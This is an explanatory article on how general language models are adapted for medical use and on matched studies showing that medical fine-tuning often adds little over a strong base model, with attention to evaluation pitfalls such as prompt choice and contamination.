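# Medical fine-tuning versus base-model quality in clinical language models

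## How a general language model is adapted to medicine

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. General models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, take questions on any subject. A medical language model is usually a general model trained further on medical material such as journal articles, clinical guidelines, exam questions, and conversations between doctors and patients. Developers offer these models to hospitals, clinicians and patients as specialized tools. Researchers disagree about how much the extra training adds, compared with starting from a better general model.

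### What a general model already contains

A general model gets its knowledge from pretraining. A developer gathers a huge body of text, called a corpus, and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The text doesn't need to be labeled by hand, which is why corpora now run to trillions of tokens.

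General pretraining data includes medical text even when nobody selects for it. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, note that most pretraining text now comes from web crawls. When they sorted a cleaned crawl of 200 billion tokens by subject, Health was one of their 24 topics. The size of the medical share depends on the corpus and on what counts as medical. *TheBlueScrubs-v1, a comprehensive curated medical dataset derived from the internet* (2025) used a fairly strict filter to extract 25.1 billion medical tokens from SlimPajama, a general corpus. That is about 4% of the 600 billion tokens that Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) reports for SlimPajama. *Reviewing Clinical Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) reports that biomedical articles and abstracts from PubMed, the US government's index of the research literature, make up about 17% of another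 general corpus.

PubMed is also the first place developers turn to for extra medical text. Its free archive, PubMed Central, has an open section of about 4.5 million full articles, according to *Biomed-Enriched* (2025). Further training a general model on these articles may well repeat text that was already in its pretraining data.

Privacy rules keep hospital notes off the web, and clinicians write them in a shorthand rarely used elsewhere. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, searched open corpora for 100 abbreviations taken from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified US hospital records. "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) occurs 10,766 times in the MIMIC-IV discharge notes and, by their estimate, 12 times with that meaning in Dolma, a corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens. Every open model they tested got AVSS wrong. Across all 100 abbreviations, frequency in the notes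 barely correlated with frequency in Dolma (a rank correlation of 0.15).

Web corpora also contain false medical claims. Jia and colleagues estimated that, among Dolma documents that took a side on each question, 61% supported the claim that fluoride causes cancer and 31% supported the claim that vaccines cause autism. These estimates are rough because they come from small samples that a language model classified.

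### Further training on medical text

The most thorough way to specialise a model is to pretrain it from scratch on medical text. The developer then controls everything, including the token vocabulary, but has to pay for all of the training. Continued pretraining, which papers often call domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), instead takes a trained general model and trains it further on medical text with the same prediction task. All the weights can still change, but they start from useful values.

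Both approaches became popular in medicine when general models were small. Google's BERT, released in 2018, had about 110 million parameters in its standard version and learned by filling in masked words rather than predicting the next one. It was trained on 3.3 billion words from Wikipedia and a collection of books. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019) expected BERT to struggle with biomedical writing, which is full of names such as BRCA1 that mean little outside the field. For *BioBERT*, they continued BERT's pretraining on PubMed text for up to 23 days on eight GPUs.

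BioBERT's additional training on medical text helped, though less on question answering than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports a gain of 12.24 points over the best earlier systems, but BERT without any medical training had already beaten those systems by 7.0 points, so the medical text accounts for about five. By the same calculation, it added about 2.6 points on recognising the names of genes, drugs and diseases.

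Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020), in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, thought that general text was a handicap. BERT's vocabulary breaks "naloxone" into four fragments and "acetyltransferase" into seven, and a model that continues from BERT keeps that vocabulary. Their PubMedBERT was trained from scratch on 14 million abstracts, which took about five days on 16 GPUs. Its combined score over 13 biomedical datasets was 81.16, against 80.34 for BioBERT, which continues from BERT, and 76.11 for BERT itself. Most of the gain over BERT therefore came from training on medical text at all, and training from scratch added less than a point over continuing from BERT.

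Even after language models had grown much larger, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2023) still wrote in *Large language models in health care* that general models lack domain knowledge and that specialised ones might remain the best choice for specialised tasks. But the medical slice of SlimPajama alone is several times larger than the whole corpus used to train PubMedBERT, so much of the gap that BioBERT filled has closed, at least for published literature.

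Continued pretraining of a large model takes a lot of computing time. *MEDITRON-70B* (2023) describes the process for Llama 2, a general 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. The training mixture contained PubMed papers, clinical guidelines and some replayed general text, and training ran at 40,200 tokens per second. *A Survey of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists MEDITRON's medical data at 48.1 billion tokens, so one pass at that speed would occupy the cluster for about two weeks.

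Newer projects focus more on the kind of text than the amount. *MedLLM* (2026) argues that PubMed consists mostly of abstract-style scientific prose, unlike the explanations and questions that users work with, and describes a corpus selected from 46 million general web documents instead. The selection rule favours passages that resemble three question sets commonly used to test medical models, so better scores on those tests would partly reflect the rule.

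### Training on questions and answers

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of the task, each pairing an input, such as a patient's question, with the answer the developer wants. Training works as before, except that usually only the answer's tokens count towards the adjustment of the model's weights. In *Med42*, Christophe, Kanithi and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 this way on about 700,000 examples, about 40% of them deliberately non-medical.

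Fine-tuning takes little computing by comparison. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on 534,000 examples in 199 GPU-hours, or about three hours on 64 GPUs. An 8-billion-parameter model took seven GPU-hours. Neither figure includes the work of producing the examples.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs even fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights, most of which are in large matrices, and trains a small correction to each matrix. Each matrix W becomes W + sBA, where B and A are thin matrices and s is a fixed scaling factor. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

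Christophe and colleagues applied LoRA at rank 8 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and trained 104 million parameters. On US licensing-style questions, the LoRA model scored 59.1%, against 61.5% for full fine-tuning. The gap was larger on Indian entrance-exam questions, at 54.7% against 60.9%.

Few developers can pay doctors to write half a million answers, so many use a stronger model to generate them. In this method, called distillation, a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. The training step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the answers come from a model instead of doctors.

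Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an openly released OpenAI model, as the teacher. It attempted each question with a reference answer eight times, and the team dropped the question if no attempt reached that answer. This removed about 8% of the multiple-choice items. The student therefore never trained on a multiple-choice question where the teacher could not match the answer key, whether the teacher or the key was wrong. A clinician audited 60 items from an earlier version of the data, and ten failed.

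Reinforcement learning trains a model without written answers to copy. The model generates its own answers, often several per question, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Answer matching is a crude scoring rule that gives one point if the final choice agrees with the answer key and zero otherwise. It works for exam questions but for little else in medicine, because tasks such as replying to a frightened parent have no answer key.

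Rubrics extend the method to open-ended questions. A rubric is a list of criteria, each with a point value, such as "tells the patient to call an ambulance". A second model usually checks which criteria an answer meets. Most of the computation goes into generating the answers and, with rubrics, grading them. Answer matching on exam questions also trains nearly the same skill that exam benchmarks measure, so gains on those benchmarks may not carry over to other work.

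### Leaving the weights alone

Prompting changes only the text that accompanies a question. That text may include instructions, a request to reason step by step, or a few worked examples. Researchers call a test without worked examples zero-shot and one with a few examples few-shot. With an elaborate prompt, GPT-4, a general OpenAI model, outscored Google's specially tuned Med-PaLM 2 on US exam questions.

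Retrieval fetches documents when a question is asked and adds them to the model's input. Zhou and colleagues list medical systems that connect ChatGPT to PubMed, clinical guidelines or UpToDate, a commercial reference work for doctors. Retrieval requires no further training, but someone must maintain the document collection and the model must process longer inputs. The model can use a new guideline once someone adds it to the collection. Retrieval works with both medical and general models, so a test that gives it to only one of two models measures the effect of retrieval as well as the difference between the models.

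### What "clinically better" can mean

A developer who calls a model clinically better may mean that it picks the right answer to exam questions more often. The developer may also mean that it does useful work on real records and questions, such as summarising a long chart correctly, or that patients receive better care when someone uses it. Only a study of patients can establish that last claim.

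The evidence gets scarcer in that order. Jia and colleagues cite a review that found only 5% of more than 500 studies of language models in medicine used data from real patient care. Zhou and colleagues found no large clinical trials of the medical models they surveyed. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues say they have no evidence on patient outcomes for their own models. They also cite earlier work in which models that did very well on exam questions did significantly worse when the same cases were presented as open conversations.

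Exam knowledge has the most tests:

- MedQA has 1,273 test questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.
- MedMCQA takes its questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The answers to its official test set are not public, so researchers report results on 4,183 validation questions.
- PubMedQA supplies a research abstract and a question to answer with yes, no or maybe. It has only 500 test questions, so a score of 75% carries a margin of nearly four points either way.
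- MedXpertQA, with 2,450 questions in the version without images, is much harder. Gemma-3-27B, a general Google model, scores 76.9% on MedQA and 16.9% here.

OpenAI's HealthBench comes closer to real use. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and a model grades each reply against criteria that physicians wrote. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had two models grade the same gpt-oss-120b answers, the scores were 59.9 and 69.3, so HealthBench results from different papers are often not comparable. HealthBench Hard (a subset of 1,000 conversations) and HealthBench Professional are scored separately.

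Clinical-note tasks use text from hospital records. In some tasks the model spells out abbreviations or extracts a diagnosis, and in others it predicts an event such as a return to hospital. The usual measure for predictions is AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient who had the event above a random patient who did not, so 50% is no better than guessing.

### Contamination

Any of these scores can be too high if the model's training data contained test questions or answers, since the model can then answer from memory. This is called contamination, and it happens easily because the training portions of the exam sets are standard fine-tuning material and the same questions appear in several collections.

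Developers can search their training data for overlap with test questions. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues flagged every training example that shared a run of eight tokens with a test question, then compared the two texts more closely. They removed 4,197 of about 600,000 examples, including 2,856 that matched MedMCQA questions. Christophe and colleagues compared meanings instead of wording and found near-duplicates for 73 of MedQA's 1,273 questions. Without those questions, their best model's score fell only from 61.5% to 61.0%.

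Such checks cover the medical data that the developer added, but not the pretraining data of the base model, the general model from which the medical one is made. Few companies publish that data. If it included the test questions, both models' scores are likely to be inflated. Subtracting the base model's score from the medical model's removes at least part of this error, while comparing the medical model with an unrelated model does not.

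### The base model's share of the score

The same subtraction settles a more common confusion. A medical model's score is its base model's score plus the effect of adaptation:

medical score = base score + effect of adaptation

Against an unrelated general model, the difference has two parts:

medical score − other score = (base score − other score) + effect of adaptation

Only comparing a medical model with its own base model under the same test conditions isolates the last term. The averages that Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues report over the four exam benchmarks show how much this can matter. MedGemma, in the last row, is Google's own medical version of Gemma-3-27B.

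| Medical model | Base model | Base score | Effect of adaptation | Medical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B-MeditronFO | Apertus-70B | 50.60 | +5.28 | 55.88 |
| Gemma-3-27B-MeditronFO | Gemma-3-27B | 58.68 | +0.58 | 59.26 |
| MedGemma-27B | Gemma-3-27B | 58.68 | +7.30 | 65.99 |

Apertus, an open Swiss model, gained more than five points from medical fine-tuning but still scored below Gemma without any such training. Someone comparing MedGemma with plain Apertus might credit the whole gap of more than 15 points to medical training, but about eight of those points already separated the general models, Gemma and Apertus.

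The scheme is only a way to account for gains and does not imply that adaptation adds a fixed amount. The models in the first two rows were trained on the same medical examples, yet Gemma's gain is within the margin of error. A better base model may have less to learn from such examples, but the team also trained Gemma with a lower learning rate, so the two runs differed in more than the base model.

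Even the gain within a matched pair can include improvements unrelated to medicine. OLMo-2-32B, another open general model in the study, gained 4.92 points from the same fine-tuning. But the scoring program often marked the base model's answers wrong because it could not read their format. With a program that accepted more answer formats, the gain shrank to 1.66 points.

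## Matched comparisons of medical models with their base models

The largest study to use this subtraction is *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025), mainly by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins. It compared ten medical language models and two medical vision-language models, which take images as well as text, with the exact general models their developers started from. The pairs range from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

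The study uses the term "domain-adaptive pretraining" loosely for all of this training, which covers several kinds of medical adaptation. Meditron's and BioMistral's developers continued pretraining on PubMed articles. Med42's developers trained mostly on questions and answers, and Clinical-Camel's developers mixed PubMed articles with exam questions and general chat conversations.

The paper reports 22 text datasets and eight image datasets, but its dataset table adds up to only 21 for text. Thirteen of the text datasets test exam knowledge: two versions of MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA, and nine medical subjects from MMLU, a general exam benchmark. Eight use clinical notes, and the model must decide whether a statement follows from a note, answer questions about a patient's records, spell out an abbreviation, or judge whether a note shows that the patient has asthma, coronary artery disease,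 diabetes or obesity. Every question has a fixed set of possible answers.

### Separate prompts and a paired test

Changing only the layout of a question can move a language model's score by several points, and the best layout may differ between models. Jeong and colleagues therefore searched for the best prompt for each model separately. They sampled ten formats that differ in headers, punctuation and spacing but not in meaning, and added one default format. They also drew ten sets of three worked examples. From the 110 combinations of format and example set, they kept the one with the highest accuracy on up to 500 validation questions, which were separate from the test questions. For prompts without worked examples, they compared only the 11 formats. If a model's developers had published a format for multiple-choice questions, as BioMistral's had, the team used that format and searched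 only over the examples.

Each model then took the test with its own best prompt. On a test of n questions, the medical model's advantage is

Δ = (1/n) Σᵢ ( 1[f_medical(xᵢ) = yᵢ] − 1[f_base(xᵢ) = yᵢ] )

Here xᵢ is the prompt for question i, yᵢ is the right answer, and 1[·] equals one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. A question adds one if only the medical model gets it right, subtracts one if only the base model does, and otherwise adds nothing.

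To check whether Δ could be due to chance, the team used a bootstrap. They drew n test questions at random with replacement, recalculated Δ, and repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. The medical model wins if the whole interval lies above zero, loses if it lies below zero, and ties otherwise.

The width of the interval depends on how often the two models disagree. Suppose only the medical model is right on 8% of MedQA's 1,273 questions, and only the base model is right on 6%. The medical model's two-point lead would count as a tie because the margin of error is also about two points. On the MMLU genetics test, which has 100 questions, the same percentages would give a margin of about seven points. A tie therefore shows only that the test could not separate the models, not that they are equally good. This matters because nine of the 13 exam datasets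 have 310 questions or fewer.

### Wins, ties and losses

The table gives the medical models' results in percent. The numbers of comparisons depend on what the paper excluded. For example, the team left Med42 out of the exam tests because its developers had trained it on those datasets.

| Test | Comparisons | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam knowledge, zero-shot | 89 | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
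| Exam knowledge, 3-shot | 89 | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Clinical notes, zero-shot | 75 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Clinical notes, 3-shot | 30 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Images, zero-shot | 16 | 6.3 | 75.0 | 18.8 |
| Images, 3-shot | 16 | 6.3 | 81.3 | 12.5 |

On exam knowledge, the medical model and its base model tied in about half the comparisons, and the base model won most of the rest. BioMistral was the only medical model that had more wins than losses both with and without worked examples. It won four of 13 comparisons without examples and six of 13 with them, and lost none, though both it and its base model scored fairly low.

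The abstract leads with the medical models' 56.7% loss rate on clinical notes, but that figure comes from only 30 comparisons. Five of the eight datasets were excluded because their notes were too long to leave room in the prompt for worked examples, and two of the remaining three test only abbreviations. With all eight datasets and no examples, the medical models won 28% of comparisons and lost 36%.

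Answer format also accounts for part of the deficit. The scoring program accepted an answer only if the generated text matched exactly one of the options. In a second run, the team restricted the models to the answer letters and took the most probable one. On zero-shot exam knowledge, losses fell from 34.8% to 14.6% and wins rose from 9.0% to 16.9%. BioMedGPT-LM, a 7-billion-parameter medical model, had lost all eight zero-shot comparisons on notes, often because it refused to answer or produced irrelevant text. When restricted to letters, it won half of them.

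So the study is better evidence that medical adaptation brought no consistent gain than that it did harm. Someone who uses such a model to generate free text would still see the failures.

### The two models that gained most on notes

Two medical models did much better than their base model on clinical notes in the zero-shot setting. Med42-v1-70B won six of eight comparisons, Clinical-Camel-70B won seven, and neither lost any. On the four disease-detection datasets, they gained around 20 points or more.

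Med42 and Clinical-Camel both come from the original Llama-2-70B, which Meta released without instruction tuning. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on general requests and responses, which makes a model answer a question instead of merely continuing the text. Without it, Llama-2-70B often fails to give a usable answer when the prompt contains no examples. The data used to train Med42 and Clinical-Camel included many question-and-answer exchanges, some of them not medical. Their gains may therefore include the general skill of answering questions, and Jeong and colleagues warn that the improvement may be overestimated for this reason.

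Meditron-70B's results support this explanation. It starts from the same Llama-2-70B, but its medical training data contained no conversations. It lost six of the eight zero-shot comparisons and won none.

Three worked examples in the prompt show Llama-2-70B what an answer looks like. In this setting, Clinical-Camel beat Llama-2-70B in none of three comparisons and lost two, while Med42-v1 still won two of three. These results aren't fully comparable with the earlier ones, because the three-example setting leaves out the disease-detection datasets, where both medical models had gained most.

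Instruction tuning can't explain every exception. Med42-v2-8B started from an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 and still won three of eight zero-shot comparisons and lost one. The 70-billion-parameter version, adapted with similar data, won one and lost two.

### After both models train on the task

Medical adaptation could also help indirectly, by giving developers a better starting point for training on a specific task. Jeong and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning both models of each pair on each dataset's training questions, using LoRA for nearly all the models.

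On exam knowledge, the medical models now did better than their base models, winning 14 of 26 comparisons, tying 12 and losing none, with an average gain of 1.6 points. Even BioMedGPT-LM, which had lost 12 of 13 exam comparisons with worked examples, won three of four. Training on medical text does seem to add something useful to the weights, but this shows up only after further training. The benefit was smaller for newer base models. The two OpenBioLLM models, built on Llama 3, won three of eight comparisons, while the two Meditron models and BioMedGPT-LM, built on Llama 2, won nine of 12.

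On clinical notes, 68 of 75 comparisons (90.7%) were ties. Med42-v1 and Clinical-Camel tied with Llama-2-70B on all eight datasets, losing their large zero-shot lead. After task training, all the models did well on the notes, regardless of size or medical training. These results suggest that the choice between a medical model and its base model matters little for a hospital with labelled examples of its task.

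### How a shared prompt creates apparent gains

These results are hard to reconcile with the gains that developers usually report. Jeong and colleagues checked how developers had evaluated nine families of medical models at release. For three families, the developers had not compared the medical model with its base model. No developer had tested whether the differences were statistically significant.

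The team then repeated its analysis less carefully. They chose the best prompt for the medical model, gave the same prompt to the base model, and declared the model with the higher raw accuracy the winner. The medical models' zero-shot win rate rose from 9.0% to 74.2% on exam knowledge, from 28.0% to 60.0% on clinical notes, and from 6.3% to 62.5% on images.

Using the same prompt for both models can change the result even when the significance test is kept, as the comparison of Clinical-Camel with Llama-2-70B shows. When each model had its own prompt and three examples, Clinical-Camel won none of 11 exam comparisons and lost four. When both used Clinical-Camel's prompt, it won six and lost none. On one MMLU subject, the two best formats had identical instructions and differed mainly in their headers. One put the word "Question" between asterisks and followed it with an equals sign, and the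 other put it after three hash marks.

Without the significance test, ties count as wins or losses. The image model LLaVA-Med won one of eight comparisons with the test and five of eight without it. If two models were equally good, the medical one would still have the higher raw accuracy about half the time, so a win rate of 50% or 60% without a significance test is little evidence that the medical model is better.

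*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gave a similar result for seven language models, with the win rate rising from 9.4% to 70.5%. It is largely the same experiment without the clinical notes and task training, so it is not an independent replication.

Separate prompts for each model are the fairer comparison when a hospital builds a model into its software, because the hospital can test prompts once and keep the best one. But a clinician asking two models a question would use the same wording for both, so separate prompts could help the base model in a way that ordinary users would not.

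### Journal cases, summaries and diagnosis codes

Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of biomedical fine-tuning for large language models*, looked at a wider range of clinical work than exam questions and short classification tasks. They chose material that developers had probably not used for medical fine-tuning, including case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*.

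The outcome depended on model size. OpenBioLLM-70B scored 66.4% on the JAMA cases, against 65% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 30% on the NEJM cases, against 64.3% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The smaller pair may not be a strict match. Jeong and colleagues list the base model of OpenBioLLM-8B as plain Llama-3-8B, without Meta's instruction tuning, so some of the 34-point gap may reflect that tuning. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because OpenBioLLM-8B won none of its 13 zero-shot exam comparisons against plain Llama-3-8B and lost seven.

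Dorfner and colleagues also used CLUE, a set of six tasks built mostly on clinical documents, and found that the general models often did better at generating text, answering questions and assigning codes. *Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?* (Dada, Koraş and colleagues, 2024) gives detailed CLUE scores for the same models, each an average over several metrics on a scale of 0 to 100.

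| Task | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | OpenBioLLM-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting a patient's problems from a note | 31.6 | 21.7 | 34.7 | 23.7 |
| Summarising patients' questions | 39.5 | 33.0 | 43.0 | 38.1 |
| Assigning diagnosis codes to discharge summaries | 27.8 | 18.9 | 50.9 | 33.8 |

The 70-billion-parameter medical model kept up on the journal cases but fell behind on all three of these tasks. On coding it lost 17 points, compared with nine for the small model.

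Dada and colleagues found that 11 of 12 medical models did worse than their base model on at least one task. The exception was BioMistral-7B-DARE, a version of BioMistral that its developers made by merging model weights. It outscored its base model, the first instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, on all six tasks. But Mistral AI's next general version, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, scored higher than BioMistral-7B-DARE on all six. On questions about long patient records, BioMistral-7B-DARE scored 30.5, compared with 30.0 for its base model and 57.4 for the newer general model.

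### Rare diseases in discharge summaries

Wu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *A hybrid framework with large language models for rare disease phenotyping*, tested small models on the realistic task of finding patients with rare diseases in MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. A dictionary program first flags every phrase that could name a rare disease. Many of these flags are wrong, because an abbreviation such as "PID" can mean primary immunodeficiency, which is rare, or pelvic inflammatory disease, which is not, and because a note may mention a disease only to rule it out. The language model then reads the surrounding text and decides whether the patient has the disease.

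Two experts labelled 362 flagged mentions in 200 summaries, and a third settled their disagreements. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted mentions that are correct) with recall (the share of true mentions that the system accepts). The dictionary alone scored 0.487.

| Model | Zero-shot F1 | Best few-shot F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.683 | 0.749 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.557 | 0.673 |
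| Mistral-7B | 0.574 | 0.589 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.522 | 0.590 |

OpenBioLLM-8B scored below Llama-3-8B both zero-shot and with examples in the prompt. The zero-shot difference was mostly in precision, 0.44 against 0.60, so the medical model let more false alarms through. BioMistral also trailed Mistral zero-shot but matched it when the prompt contained examples. Wu and colleagues conclude that the medical models were inferior, which fits the first pair better than the second. AlpaCare, their third medical model, scored lowest of all, but it is based on Llama 2, which they did not test as a language model filter, so its score doesn't show the effect of its medical training.

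The best zero-shot score, 0.692, came from Phi3-mini, a general model from Microsoft with only 3.8 billion parameters. Adding a textbook-style definition of each disease to the prompt changed every model's zero-shot F1 by about 0.01 or less, so the models were probably not limited by a lack of knowledge about the diseases. Wu and colleagues point instead to weak understanding of the instructions and the notes.

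### Judging a research paper

Medical training might also be expected to improve a model's ability to read research critically. In *CareMedEval dataset*, Bonzi, Guiggi and colleagues (2025) collected 534 questions about 37 scientific articles from French exams for sixth-year medical students. The questions ask, for example, what kind of study an article describes or what its main limitation is. Each has five options, of which 2.6 are correct on average. The strictest score, the exact match rate, is the share of questions for which the model picks all the correct options and no others.

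With the full article in the prompt, the scores within three matched pairs were:

- Gemma-3-27B scored 0.27 and MedGemma-27B scored 0.28.
- Qwen3-8B scored 0.19 and the medical II-Medical-8B scored 0.13.
- Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.10 and its medical version scored 0.11.

Bonzi and colleagues checked these gaps with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the medical model alone is right on b questions and the base model alone on c, the usual statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), and values above about 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. MedGemma's one-point lead is about five of the 534 questions, so it would be significant only if there were six or fewer questions that just one of the two models got right. The only significant gap was between II-Medical-8B and the general model Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-8B was ahead.

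Reasoning made a much larger difference, raising Qwen3-8B's score from 0.19 to 0.35 when the model generated a chain of reasoning before its answer. This matters when comparing a medical model that reasons at length with a general one that answers directly.

Bonzi and colleagues gave all the models in this experiment the same French prompt. Jeong and colleagues showed how much a shared prompt can distort a comparison, but that distortion came from choosing the prompt to suit the medical model, which Bonzi and colleagues did not do.

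### Limits of the matched evidence

The models in these studies are old. Most of the medical models are based on Llama 2, Llama 3 or the first Mistral, and the newest general models in Jeong and colleagues' study date from 2024. Results for newer pairs are more mixed. Of the six models that Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues fine-tuned, three improved significantly on exam questions and three did not. In *Medmarks* (2026), six recent medical models outperformed their general counterparts on most datasets, but at least one of those pairs is not closely matched. Baichuan-M2 had a mean win rate of 0.552 against 0.500 for its base model, Qwen 2.5 32B, but Baichuan-M2 is a reasoning model and Qwen 2.5 32B is not.

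Jeong and colleagues also tested only questions with fixed answers, and they say that an analysis like theirs might find gains on open-ended work. The CLUE results suggest otherwise for the models tested there. So does *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025), which compared the medical HuatuoGPT-o1-7B with Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of open-ended questions about patient records. The difference was not significant on either set in a paired bootstrap, though this was only one pair of small models.

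The training data leaves a larger gap in the evidence. Jeong and colleagues list mainly PubMed articles, guidelines, exam questions and general conversations as adaptation material. OpenBioLLM's data is undisclosed, and none of the other language models has hospital notes among its main listed sources. The study's tests on notes therefore measure whether training on medical literature carries over to hospital writing, and it mostly did not. Training on the notes themselves might help, since hospital shorthand rarely appears on the web, but these tests can't show whether it would.

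Some of the researchers work for companies with an interest in the answer. Jeong's co-authors include employees of Abridge, which sells AI software for clinical documentation and helped fund the work, and of Mistral AI, which makes general models. Dada's co-authors include employees of Microsoft and NVIDIA, and Wu's include employees of the drug company UCB. Mistral AI would benefit from a finding that general models are good enough, but the only medical model in Jeong's study that consistently beat its base model on exam knowledge was BioMistral, which is built on a Mistral AI model. Jeong's and Dada's teams have published their evaluation code, and the models are public, so others can rerun the comparisons.

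## Developers' own training experiments

Most of the medical models in those comparisons learned from articles and exam questions, through continued pretraining or supervised fine-tuning. Developers have since added distillation from stronger models, reinforcement learning and medical images, and some report much larger gains. Google and the South Korean internet company NAVER have each described every stage of training such a model and tested it against its base model.

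### How Google trained MedGemma

Google released MedGemma in 2025, mainly in two sizes based on its general Gemma 3 models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. The 4B model accepts images and text, and the main 27B version accepts only text. Google trained the two quite differently, according to *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025).

Google did no continued pretraining on the 27B text model. It reused its Gemma 3 recipe for post-training, the stage that teaches a pretrained model to respond to requests, and added medical questions. The first step was distillation, in which the 27B model learned from a larger model's answers to about 198,500 questions from seven public medical sets (92% from MedMCQA) and 200,000 similar questions that the larger model had written. Google then reused the public questions for reinforcement learning.

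MeditronFO's student models learned only from the text of their teacher's answers. MedGemma also learned from the probabilities that its teacher gave to other possible next tokens. As Sellergren, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, Google samples 256 candidate tokens at each point in the text and trains the student to reduce

loss = − Σᵥ p_teacher(v) · log p_student(v)

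where v runs over the sampled tokens. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If the teacher gives "viral" nearly the same probability as "bacterial", the student picks that up too, which it couldn't do from one written answer.

The 4B model went through two earlier stages because it had to handle images. Google first retrained its image encoder, which turns pictures into numbers the language model can use, on more than 33 million medical images with matching text. About 32.6 million were small patches of pathology slides. Medical images made up only 2% of the training mixture so that the encoder would keep its skill with ordinary pictures. Google then continued the language model's pretraining to adapt it to the changed encoder, giving medical images a weight of 10%. It added no medical text at this stage because it considered Gemma 3's original training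 mixture general and large enough.

### MedGemma's gains on text

The table gives Google's own scores, in percent. MMLU-Pro is a general exam and the other tests are medical.

| Test | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 50.7 | 64.4 | 74.9 | 87.7 |
| MedMCQA | 45.4 | 55.7 | 62.6 | 74.2 |
| PubMedQA | 68.4 | 73.4 | 73.4 | 76.8 |
| MedXpertQA, text only | 11.6 | 14.2 | 15.7 | 25.7 |
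| MMLU-Pro | 43.6 | 39.1 | 67.5 | 60.2 |

MedGemma 27B scored almost 13 points higher than Gemma on MedQA, but the comparison isn't like-for-like. Google labels the MedGemma score "with test-time scaling", which means using extra computing on each answer, for example by generating several answers and keeping the most common one. The Gemma score has no such label.

Outside testing suggests that the gain is real but smaller than in Google's figures. Google reported that MedGemma 27B leads Gemma by an average of 9.45 points across the four medical exams. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found a lead of 7.3 points, because Gemma scored about two points higher in their tests than in Google's.

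MedGemma does well on exams because nearly all of its training data was exam questions. But the 27B model also gained ten points on MedXpertQA, which Google kept out of training entirely, so it learned more than the patterns in particular question sets. It was also tested in AgentClinic, a simulation in which the model questions a patient, orders tests and names a diagnosis. Its accuracy there rose from 50.7% to 56.2% on 215 cases derived from MedQA, and from 35.2% to 46.0% on 200 cases derived from hospital records. The first gain is only about 12 cases and could be due to chance.

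Medical training also lowered some scores. The 4B model lost seven points on a college biology test, and both sizes scored lower on MMLU-Pro. Google calls the losses on general tests minor, but the 27B model's 7.3-point drop on MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions is well outside sampling error. Part of the drop may come from different test settings, because Google took the Gemma scores from earlier publications.

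Another experiment compares broad medical training with training on a single task. Google wrote questions about synthetic patient records, and Gemma 3 27B answered 84.2% of them correctly, compared with 86.3% for MedGemma 27B. After reinforcement learning on 10,437 questions of the same type, MedGemma reached 93.6%. The task training added more than three times as much as the earlier medical training, which fits what Jeong and colleagues found when they fine-tuned both models of each pair. However, the evidence is thin because the test questions covered only 19 synthetic patients, whose records contained no clinical notes.

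### Why images gained most

MedGemma's largest gains were on images. In one test, the model grades diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale from a photograph of the retina. Gemma 3 4B scored 14.4%, worse than guessing, and MedGemma 4B scored 64.9%. On pathology patches the score rose from 37.1% to 69.8%, and on photographs of skin conditions from 52.5% to 71.8%.

Larger general models also did poorly on the retinal task. Gemma 3 27B scored 20.3%, and Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.7%. The web has a great deal of text about diabetes but probably few retinal photographs graded by a specialist. The base model had therefore learned little about the task, and training on MedGemma's 199,258 retinal images could add a lot. Skin photographs are much easier to find on the web, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 81.0% on the skin task, well above MedGemma.

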